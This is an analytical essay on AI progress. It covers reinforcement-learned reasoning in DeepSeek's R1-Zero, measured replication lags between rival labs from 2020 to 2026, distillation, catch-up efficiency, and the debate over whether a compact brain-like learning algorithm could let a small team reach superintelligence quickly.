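In 2023 Paul Christiano could still call game-playing programs an exception, because the most useful AI systems mostly imitated people. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that a language model, R1-Zero, learned to reason by trial and error, with no human-written examples of reasoning to copy during that stage of training.

The model receives a question and an instruction to think first and then answer, in separate marked sections. It writes several attempts. A program then gives a reward for the right answer, which it checks by matching the answer or running the code, and a reward for the right format. The training method scores each attempt against the others:

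advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that two of eight attempts are right, a right answer earns 1, and all eight follow the format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attempts don't change the model. The method is similar to the one OpenAI had used for Dota but needs less computation.

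During this training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to reconsider earlier steps, which nobody had programmed it to do.

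Despite its name, R1-Zero did not start from random parameters as AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek began with its V3 model, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens of text, much of it human writing that must have included many worked solutions. The method could not have worked from random parameters. A random network chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, so it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Every attempt would fail and every advantage would be zero, leaving nothing to learn from. A game of Go between two random players still has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game.

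DeepSeek's work on smaller models also suggests that the starting knowledge matters. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* reports that small models learned more from copying the full R1's written reasoning than from the same reinforcement learning. Human examples still helped the large model, although in Go the program without them had won. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed several languages, so DeepSeek built the full R1 by first training on a small set of examples that people had helped to design. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company's finding that this version performed better than R1-Zero.

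Epoch AI has estimated that the step to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If that is right, it equals nearly a year and a half of growth in training compute at fivefold a year. This would be one of the larger single gains since the transformer, although it is probably greatest on questions with checkable answers.

### What people still had to supply

AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and R1-Zero all learned without demonstrations of the task, but each depended on a reliable way to recognise success. This came from the rules in Go and Dota, and from an answer key in mathematics.

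Self-play also generates its own training problems. An opponent exactly as strong as the learner always provides problems of the right difficulty, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) pointed out that the training data therefore improves along with the player. R1-Zero had no opponent, so it needed another source of questions, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the sources used are unknown. Other developers buy many of their questions from experts.

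A language model could write its own questions where a computer can check the answers, but most other work, such as writing a good letter, has no such check. When DeepSeek extended R1's training beyond reasoning problems, it added rewards from a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

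## How quickly rival laboratories matched each other, and by what means

In December 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson made opposite predictions about whether AI projects could use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky expected the projects to build such different machines that whatever one learned would be useless to the rest. Hanson expected the designs to become alike and their owners to share improvements.

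On page 278 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody who started a new AI program could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. He thought the obstacle went deeper than a lack of standards. Two AIs that ran the same code and saw the same apple would each form their own concept of it, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". He wrote that it was usually easier to relearn everything from raw examples, and that cheaper computing would make this easier still. Changes to a program's code would be just as hard to pass on, so a machine that improved itself would keep the gains to itself. He allowed exceptions for AIs that people had designed to trade with each other, for very advanced machines, and for the few general algorithms that many programs could use.

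Hanson replied three days later (p. 339) that almost every new technology begins in many styles and then settles on one. Early car makers tried steam, and cities tried sending mail through pneumatic tubes. He added that people who keep to odd standards usually end up on the margins. He thought AI researchers neglected compatibility because they wanted to write papers, and that commercial developers would try much harder to make their systems compatible. He had already argued in November (p. 14) that farming and industry spread their benefits more evenly than earlier breakthroughs, mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky answered (p. 16) that projects with different values would have less reason to share than Engelbart and his fellow scientists.

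Hanson was right about the designs, since nearly every leading language model since 2018 has been a transformer. But Yudkowsky was right that two machines cannot simply exchange what they have learned, even when they have the same design. Take two tiny networks that read the numbers x and y and have both learned to output 3x − 2y. Training starts from random parameters, so they may have arranged the same solution in a different order:

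network A: unit 1 = x, unit 2 = y, output = 3 × unit 1 − 2 × unit 2

network B: unit 1 = y, unit 2 = x, output = −2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2

For x = 2 and y = 1, both networks give the right answer, 4. Averaging their parameters turns both units into (x + y)/2, and the merged network adds half of each unit to give 1.5. Real networks have thousands of units in each layer, and two separate training runs practically never arrange them alike. Averaging can work for copies of one trained network that developers have trained further in different ways, because those copies still share an arrangement.

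Developers do roughly what Yudkowsky described, each repeating the learning from similar collections of text. Hanson's market in finished pieces of knowledge exists only in part, where one company releases a trained network and others build on it. Improvements can still spread between developers, although Yudkowsky concluded from this pattern that they would stay local. Design ideas spread through papers and people, and any language model can learn from the text another one produces.

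### Six cases from 2020 to 2026

The replication lag is the time between one laboratory reaching a level of ability and a rival matching it. It depends heavily on what counts as a match. The last three rivals in the table are open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

| Leader | Rival that matched it | Lag | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | about 14 months | Similar number of parameters |
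| GPT-3, May 2020 | GLaM, December 2021 | 18 months | Average score on 29 language tests |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 352 days | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Mathematics and coding tests |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 8.4 months | Epoch Capabilities Index |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |

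Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters, three billion more than GPT-3. That is a weak form of matching, because a model of the same size can be much worse. Google's GLaM is a better example of matching. Google reported that it outperformed GPT-3 on average across 29 tests, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 16% more than GPT-3's. However, Google never released GLaM, so outsiders had to rely on Google's own figures.

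The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI used it to find which model led on each date since GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 kept the lead until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which Epoch AI dates to 29 February 2024.

How long DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's o1 depends on the version of o1 and the measure used. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024 and the full model on 5 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about six weeks after the full o1, and reported that it scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the full o1. On Epoch AI's index, an updated R1 of 28 May 2025 scores 142.2 and o1 scores 142.3. If that update was the first version to match o1 overall, the lag was closer to six months.

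The two cases from 2026 differ for a similar reason. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scores 150.0. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) instead uses the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and measures an open model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind, since it matched GPT-5.4's score of 51. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. An open model can therefore have a short lag by this measure and still score far below the leading model.

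### Averages over many models

Comparisons of famous pairs of models can be cherry-picked, so it helps to track all the leading models. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months for the period since January.

For every day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model so far and looked back for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Closed models had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so a plain comparison of scores puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind at release. But the index is uncertain by several points. If the leaders were not significantly better than Kimi K2.6 until their scores approached 156, in early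 February 2026, the lag would shrink to about two and a half months.

Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates all the scores. It counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, because a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

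Epoch AI's figures in points suggest an even longer delay. The gap averaged eight points in 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

Other measurements mostly fall between these figures. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

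Competition among the leaders themselves looks faster. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top place between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures count models, not companies, though people often cite them as evidence that no company can stay ahead for long. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and OpenAI's o1 then replaced it and led for another 98, keeping the company in front for 194 days. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro held the top place in succession for 161 days, from 10 June until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November. A company's lead has therefore sometimes lasted five or six months, although that is still much shorter than GPT-4's year.

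Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that some leads would last moderately longer if it counted only significant differences.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Public benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private than on public ones, and suggests that their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. This can happen without cheating. If a team tries twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best public scores, some of the improvement is luck or skill specific to those tests.

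Companies also have models that outsiders can't test. Epoch AI's data include an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026 but did not release, and the index gives it no score. Companies can also release models months after training or announcing them. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but the version that Epoch AI tested dates from 16 April 2025. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Measuring from those earlier dates would lengthen the lags, though the rivals presumably had unreleased models too.

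Matching a rival's test scores is also different from being able to do the same work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that two open models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. These are industry analysts' judgements, not measurements. If they are right, R1's match with o1 on mathematics and coding tests in January 2025 was weak evidence of how useful it would be to paying customers.

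Another difficulty is that a lag can be measured only once it is over. When Epoch AI's study ended on 28 May 2026, no open model in its data had reached GPT-5.5's score of 158.2, so a list of completed lags would omit that lead. If leads were getting longer, the list would miss the most recent and longest ones.

Other errors can make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often use open models through hosting companies, such as Fireworks and Together, which appear in Epoch AI's table. A host that installs a model badly or compresses it too much can lower its score. Epoch AI thinks the two problems it lists tend to make its own estimate too short.

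### Papers, people and hardware

Reading what the leader publishes is the most visible way for rivals to catch up, but the three best-known cases do not show that openness alone decides how long a lead lasts. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 described the model's design, size and training text, and rivals still needed more than a year to match it. OpenAI disclosed very little about how it built GPT-4 and o1, yet rivals matched GPT-4 in about a year and o1 in about four months. They could still rely on older papers. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with a refinement of a reinforcement learning method that OpenAI had published in 2017.

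Publication matters more for the next group of followers. DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1 and released the parameters, so other laboratories could copy R1 much more easily than DeepSeek could copy o1. Small improvements also spread through publication. Within a year of Muon's appearance, Moonshot AI was using this optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun.

Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus later ended GPT-4's lead. All eight inventors of the transformer had left Google by the end of 2023, some to start their own companies.

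A more recent example is Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick scored almost ten points below o1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025, although o1 was already four months old. That summer Meta made very large offers to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and hired a number of them. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, a level that closed models had first passed two months earlier. The new staff cannot account for all of this, because Meta also had one of the largest computing budgets in the world, but its budget was already large when it fell behind.

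Cheaper hardware cannot account for lags of only a few months between rival laboratories. The computing power that a dollar buys has been growing by about 49% a year, so a follower four months behind pays only about 12% less for the same work (1.49^(1/3) ≈ 1.14). Falling prices do help a small company to repeat something several years old. Rising budgets explain more of the short lags, since the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or 1.7-fold in four months.

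Knowing that something is possible also saves a rival a good deal of work. In September 2024 OpenAI gave few details of how it had trained o1, but said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to reason. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November.

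A simple calculation shows how much time such a hint can save. Suppose that ten research directions look equally promising, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. The first team to search finds the right one after 5.5 months on average. A rival who learns which one worked needs one month, and a rival who learns only that it is one of two needs 1.5 months on average. The real saving is probably larger, since a team that does not know whether any direction works may give up. A leader cannot keep its discovery entirely secret once it releases the product, because the release reveals that the discovery exists.

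### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Many companies do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones.

The fullest form uses the stronger model's probabilities. Suppose that the text is "The capital of Australia is". Ordinary training shows the network one correct token, "Canberra". A stronger model, the teacher, might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. The student model then learns by reducing this loss, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are its own probabilities for the three cities:

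loss = −(0.90 × ln p₁ + 0.08 × ln p₂ + 0.02 × ln p₃)

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a single example also teaches the student how much more probability to give the wrong answer Sydney than the wrong answer Melbourne.

A rival can normally only send questions to the leader's model and collect the text of its answers, without seeing all of these probabilities. Those answers can still save a great deal of computation. If a model in reinforcement learning solves a hard problem once in 64 attempts, it needs about 64 attempts to produce each good example. If a stronger model solves the same problem half the time, a rival can get a good example from it in about two attempts, and can also ask for exactly the kinds of example its own model needs.

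DeepSeek's small models benefited from copying R1's written reasoning. OpenAI tried to prevent such copying by showing users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so R1 is a poor example of direct copying. DeepSeek's base model may still have picked up some habits from OpenAI's models indirectly, because its training data from the web already contained many of their answers.

Companies now treat distillation as a serious threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of responses from its Claude models. An accusation by a competitor does not show how much the responses helped. Copying a leader's answers can bring a follower close to the leader's level but does little to help it go further. The follower also can't start until the leader has released something to copy.

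### What Patel infers from quick catch-up

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argued that data must be "the real driver of progress" because rivals catch up so quickly, citing Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag. If progress came mainly from training tricks and small changes to the architecture, he reasoned, followers would find it hard to catch up, because nobody can extract a trick from a rival model's answers. Data are easier to copy, since anyone with access to a model can collect as many of its answers as they can pay for.

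Compute estimates give the argument some support. Epoch AI estimates that training open models such as Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 took 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. With less than a tenth of the compute, followers would have trouble staying within a few months of the leaders unless they had another valuable input, and the answers produced by the leaders' models are an obvious candidate.

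But tricks also spread through papers, released code and people who change jobs, as Muon and the staff of Anthropic show. Rivals' quick catch-up therefore rules out the idea that progress depends on tricks that stay secret, though it does not show that tricks matter little.

GPT-4 also fits Patel's explanation poorly. Developers could buy its answers within months of its release, and they trained many smaller models on them, yet nobody overtook it for almost a year. Distillation was already available, so a lack of compute and of experience with very large training runs probably held the followers back.

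Distillation also does not easily explain how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep overtaking each other. Their terms of service forbid using their models' answers to build competing models, and a company that takes the lead must have done something the previous leader had not. Shared data could still play a part, because the same suppliers sell expert-made training tasks to several of these companies. This is a weaker claim than Patel's, because it would mean that the leaders are all buying similar knowledge at the same time, not that the knowledge is easy to copy afterwards.

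### Catch-up efficiency

In December 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that the training compute needed to match an earlier model had been falling 16- to 60-fold a year. Most estimates of the general improvement in training methods are around threefold a year.

These numbers measure different things. The institute's team looked only at the models that reached each level with the least compute, so it compared the most compute-efficient followers with whoever had reached that level before. It also included gains from the later stages of training. If a follower used distillation, the team's figure leaves out the compute the leader used to train the teacher model, which makes the follower look efficient.

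Pairs of models from Epoch AI's data show how much depends on the starting point:

| Earlier model | Later model with a higher score | Time between them | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) | 21 months | 6.4-fold |
| Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴) | under 7 months | 86-fold |

The first pair implies an improvement of about 2.8-fold a year, and the second implies more than a thousandfold. Grok 4 used far more compute than other models with similar scores, so almost any later model looks efficient next to it. Epoch AI also calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative.

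GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 are a less extreme pair. Epoch AI does not give the compute for K2.6, but if it was about the same as for K2.5, Moonshot AI passed GPT-5's score 8.4 months later with one-eleventh of the compute. That is a reduction of about 32-fold a year, near the middle of Epoch AI's range. One pair cannot confirm the range, especially as Epoch AI also considers its GPT-5 figure speculative.

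If the range is right, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader after seven to ten months. At threefold a year, it would need about two years. The observed lags of the open models are much closer to the first figure. A laboratory with a large budget therefore leads a competent rival with a tenth as much money by less than a year, as long as the rival can see what the leader has done.

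The 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency among followers does not show how fast the leader could improve with fixed hardware, or how fast a self-improving machine could advance alone. Followers have advantages that a leader lacks. They know which abilities are within reach, can often read how to achieve them, and may be able to copy answers.

### What replication proves

The record is strong evidence against any one laboratory gaining a lasting advantage. Between 2020 and 2026, leads in language models seem to have lasted from a few months to a year and a half, and one of the earliest was the longest. Hanson's expectation that leaks would keep the leaders close together has held up well.

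Fast replication is much weaker evidence about whether progress comes from a few insights or many small ones, because short lags are expected either way once information leaks. If a laboratory published one simple idea that brought a large improvement, every rival would adopt it within months, as they did with the transformer. If progress came from a thousand small refinements, the lags would also be short, because refinements leak through papers and staff and other teams often find them independently.

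Rivals took 14 to 18 months to match GPT-3, but DeepSeek matched o1 in four. GPT-3 was an old design on a new scale, and its recipe was public. Rivals mainly lacked the money and the willingness to spend it. The advance behind o1 was closer to an idea. OpenAI kept the recipe secret, but a company that already had a strong base model could try the idea cheaply. Two cases are not many, and by 2024 far more laboratories had the chips and the experience to respond. Still, the cases suggest that a good idea is easier to match than a large budget. If the small team that Yudkowsky imagined found a decisive insight and showed the results to the world, richer rivals would probably have the insight within months.

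Yudkowsky could answer that a lead of a few months might be enough, since a takeoff lasting weeks or hours would fit inside a four-month lead. The measured lags all come from a time when people did most of the research, so they cannot rule out such a fast takeoff. But they count against his claim that a two-year takeoff would suit his argument equally well. At the present rate of replication, rivals would have several chances to catch up in that time, unless the leading project kept its methods and results entirely secret.

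On page 281 of the debate book, he accepted that machines able to do AI research themselves could trade improvements, even if they had different designs. But this would matter only if many such machines existed before any one of them had taken off, and he doubted that would happen. By 2026, AI agents from several companies were making small improvements to the training of language models, and no single project had pulled away from the others. These agents fall well short of the machines he had in mind, which would understand why an algorithm works. If their successors reach that level at several companies within a few months of each other, there will be many machines able to trade improvements before any one takes off, which he thought unlikely.

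## The claim that a decisive insight is still missing

The expectation that rival companies will keep catching up with each other assumes that they are all taking the right approach. Some researchers think language models are a detour, and that a compact way of learning, closer to the brain's, would need a tiny fraction of their data and compute. If they are right, the record since 2012 is weak evidence about the decisive insight, because nobody has had it yet.

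### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who put the small improvements to language models since 2018 at about tenfold in all, doubts that such work will ever produce superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field. He set out his reasons in 2025, and they run roughly as follows:

1. People can found companies and fly to the moon without help from any other intelligent being, and no AI can run such projects alone. Some learning algorithm must therefore be capable of it.
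2. That algorithm is fairly simple. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a nearly uniform sheet of about 100 million repeating units that starts with random connections. Its design has to fit into some 25,000 genes that also specify the rest of the body.
3. Nobody has found the algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of the cortex, but the simulations based on them are toys.
4. Language models lack it. They get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, so they have a natural ceiling at what people already know.
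5. The algorithm needs little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level mind at human speed, and could also train it from scratch.
6. Once such a system does anything impressive, it is almost finished. It cannot borrow ability by imitation, so all its essential parts must already work. He puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years.

Byrnes concludes that a small group could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within a single training run, while the rest of the world looked much as it does now. His argument from the genome is close to Yudkowsky's, but his conclusion does not depend on an AI that improves itself. He thinks that by the time a machine is good enough at AI research to improve itself, it will be good at everything else too.

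His compute estimate is a thousandth of what language models needed in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the standard. The eight H100 chips in Barnett's calculation would do that much computation in about a month.

One might object that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. Byrnes answers that people were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework, and that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize. These cases show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but not that AI is missing one. He also chose not to defend the claim that language models will fall short, saying only that we will probably find out soon.

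### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments, mainly arguing that a new kind of AI would also arrive gradually, because people would build bad versions before good ones. They would run the bad versions on very large computers and combine them with language models. He expected this to let somebody automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He did not insist that language models will reach superintelligence.

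Byrnes doubts there would be much to combine. He thinks the cortex is the secret of human intelligence, and that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful parts. In his view, a brain-like system missing an essential part could do only what language models can already do, so few people would notice it.

Greenblatt also denied that a simple core would make the research quick. He wrote that a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, yet developing them took many years of research. The history of the transformer supports him, since its formula fits on one line but its inventors still needed a great deal of trial and error. Byrnes expects research to go faster once people understand the cortex in outline, because about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will supply the details. Greenblatt thought this possible but unlikely.

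They disagreed most about imitation. Byrnes gave the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when he says something she does not understand. A language model trained on Bob's words instead learns to repeat them in the same situation. He thought that giving Alice this reflex would hinder her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat, since training on miscellaneous computer code makes them better at many other tasks. He saw no reason developers could not find some use for human examples in a brain-like system. Results from game-playing systems mostly support Greenblatt. AlphaStar depended on human games, and the version of AlphaGo that started from human games ended up not far behind the one that did not.

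Byrnes compared his future AI to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled player and very little more to take beyond all of them. Greenblatt put rough numbers on this. He measured skill in standard deviations among human Go players and estimated that each tenfold increase in compute raised the program by two to four. From a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one is about 5.5, so the climb takes perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase near the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same climb would take

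10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more compute

Starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than xAI used for Grok 4. Better algorithms would reduce the figure, and general ability may not rise with compute the way skill at Go does. But if Greenblatt is even roughly right, a basement project could reach human level and then lack the hardware to go further.

### How much less data people need

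Much of the appeal of Byrnes's view comes from how little people need to read. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* puts the training text of a competitive language model at 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. People often compare this with about 200 million words for a person. Someone who hears and reads 27,000 words a day, about as many as in three hours of steady talk, takes in nearly 10 million a year and reaches 200 million at about twenty. By eighty the total would be nearly 800 million, so the usual figure fits a young adult better than a whole lifetime.

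At 1.3 tokens per word, the twenty-year-old has taken in 260 million tokens, and the model has trained on about 115,000 times as many. The daily word count is a guess, but even if it is too low by a factor of three, the model's total would still be tens of thousands of times larger. At Chinchilla's ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, 260 million tokens suit a network of 13 million parameters. That is about a tenth the size of the NanoGPT speedrun model, and no language model that small comes close to a twenty-year-old's abilities.

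The comparison leaves out everything a person learns without words. LeCun, who now runs a company that develops an alternative to language models, described a calculation to an investor in it (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye has about a million nerve fibres that carry roughly one byte a second:

16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

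The child has therefore received about as many bytes through the eyes as the model has from text. LeCun concludes from this that text is the wrong thing to learn from. The comparison also suggests that the brain may use data less efficiently than the word count implies.

However, raw byte counts overstate how much a child has to learn from. A view of the same room changes little from one second to the next, while each page of a filtered text collection is mostly new. Children who are blind from birth receive none of these visual bytes and still learn to talk and reason. For language, at least, most of the gap is probably real, but a model also learns far more facts than any person does.

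Another objection is that evolution supplied what the child does not have to learn. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, discussed it with Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*). He found it strong for sight, hearing and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours, but Sutskever thought his own ability to recognise cars was already good enough for driving when he was five, and evolution may have provided much of that ability. He thought the objection was weak for mathematics and programming, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn those well too, he reasoned, they may simply have "better machine learning, period".

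The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. Its 750 megabytes would amount to less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's training text, so evolution cannot have passed on a comparable store of knowledge, though it could have passed on a very good learning procedure. This supports Byrnes's claim that a compact method exists, but it doesn't show how easy that method is to find. Sutskever mentioned another possible obstacle, that neurons may do more computation than people think.

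### Who else expects new ideas

Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks a new age of research is beginning, "just with big computers". He told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises programming contests for 10,000 hours and wins them, but does worse in a later career than a talented classmate who practised for 100.

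Sutskever believes that some "machine learning principle" explains the human advantage. He says he has an idea of what it is but would not describe it, so outsiders cannot evaluate it. He gave a better argument that a modest team could test such an idea, pointing out that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 chips. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, is not a low-budget project, as it had raised $3 billion. Unlike Byrnes, he expects several very powerful AIs to appear at about the same time, because the release of one would show rivals that a different approach was possible.

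LeCun has a more specific proposal, which is to build world models. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the next state. A machine can then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He told Gamble that he had spent about ten years trying and failing to train such models by predicting every pixel of a video. If someone lets go of a pen balanced on a hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. His current design first turns the scene into an abstract description that leaves out such unpredictable details, then makes its predictions within that description.

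French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at that year's RAISE Summit, LeCun dismissed the whole era of language models as a detour. But he makes an exception for mathematics and programming, where he thinks most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols. AI research consists mainly of those two activities, so language models might help to find whatever they lack. Byrnes, however, expects them to be no more important for this than earlier research tools such as search engines.

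Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a milder position. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as calling today's systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence and lists the gaps he named. The table compares the four men's counts.

| Who | What is missing | How many ideas | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | The brain's learning algorithm | In effect one | 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
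| Sutskever | Reliable generalisation | One undisclosed principle, no total | 5 to 20 years from 2025 |
| LeCun | World models | No number | More than 5 years from 2026 |
| Hassabis | Learning from few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, better planning | "Maybe" one or two | 5 to 10 years from 2026 |

These numbers are lower than the ten or so insights that Yudkowsky guessed in 2011, but they are guesses too. Some people on both sides also have a financial interest in the answer. Sutskever and LeCun have each raised at least a billion dollars for companies that need the present approach to fall short. Dario Amodei, who predicted at the same Davos meeting that AI would do Nobel-level research within two years, runs a company that needs it to succeed.

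### Alexander's reply

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, grants that a new idea may be necessary and denies that it must be far away. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted for T years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that the next breakthrough arrives within t years is

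t / (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old when he wrote. The chance of an equally big advance is therefore 3/(9+3), or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. He notes that many people who expect language models alone to be enough also think it will take three to five years.

The formula uses no information about AI, and it supports expecting a long wait as much as a short one. By the same arithmetic, there is a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Alexander thinks it should come sooner, because many more researchers are looking and AI systems will help them. His list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, although the field was much smaller then.

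His other argument concerns what happens after the discovery. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building up scale, and a new method could use their computers immediately. He expects the large companies to ignore rival methods while scaling still works. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress will continue at its old rate. Byrnes, by contrast, expects the winning method to be obscure until it is nearly complete. Alexander's argument depends on a workable proposal being available when companies need one, and he gives no evidence that it would be.

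Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised Byrnes's view that an imitator cannot become a continual learner, a system that keeps learning from experience after release. One reply was that developers have little reason to build this ability while they replace their models every few months. Another reader argued that slow learning would be useless in practice, because an AI that learns a hundred times more slowly than a person would need 500 to 1,000 demonstrations of a task that a person learns from five or ten.

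### What would count as evidence

The present approach showed no sign of slowing by the spring of 2026. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose by about 11.6 points a year both from o1 to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Sutskever would answer that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests, so scores rise faster than usefulness. The gains are consistent with Byrnes's view, since he expects language models to keep improving without ever reaching AGI.

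The strongest evidence for a missing insight would be a new design that matched the leading models with a thousandth of their compute. For GPT-5, that would be about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The compute that later developers need to match an earlier model has been falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, which comes to about a thousandfold in two years without any new kind of AI. The new design would therefore have to match models only a few months old, without training on their answers. A system that reached adult competence from a few hundred million words would be equally convincing, even if it used a lot of compute.

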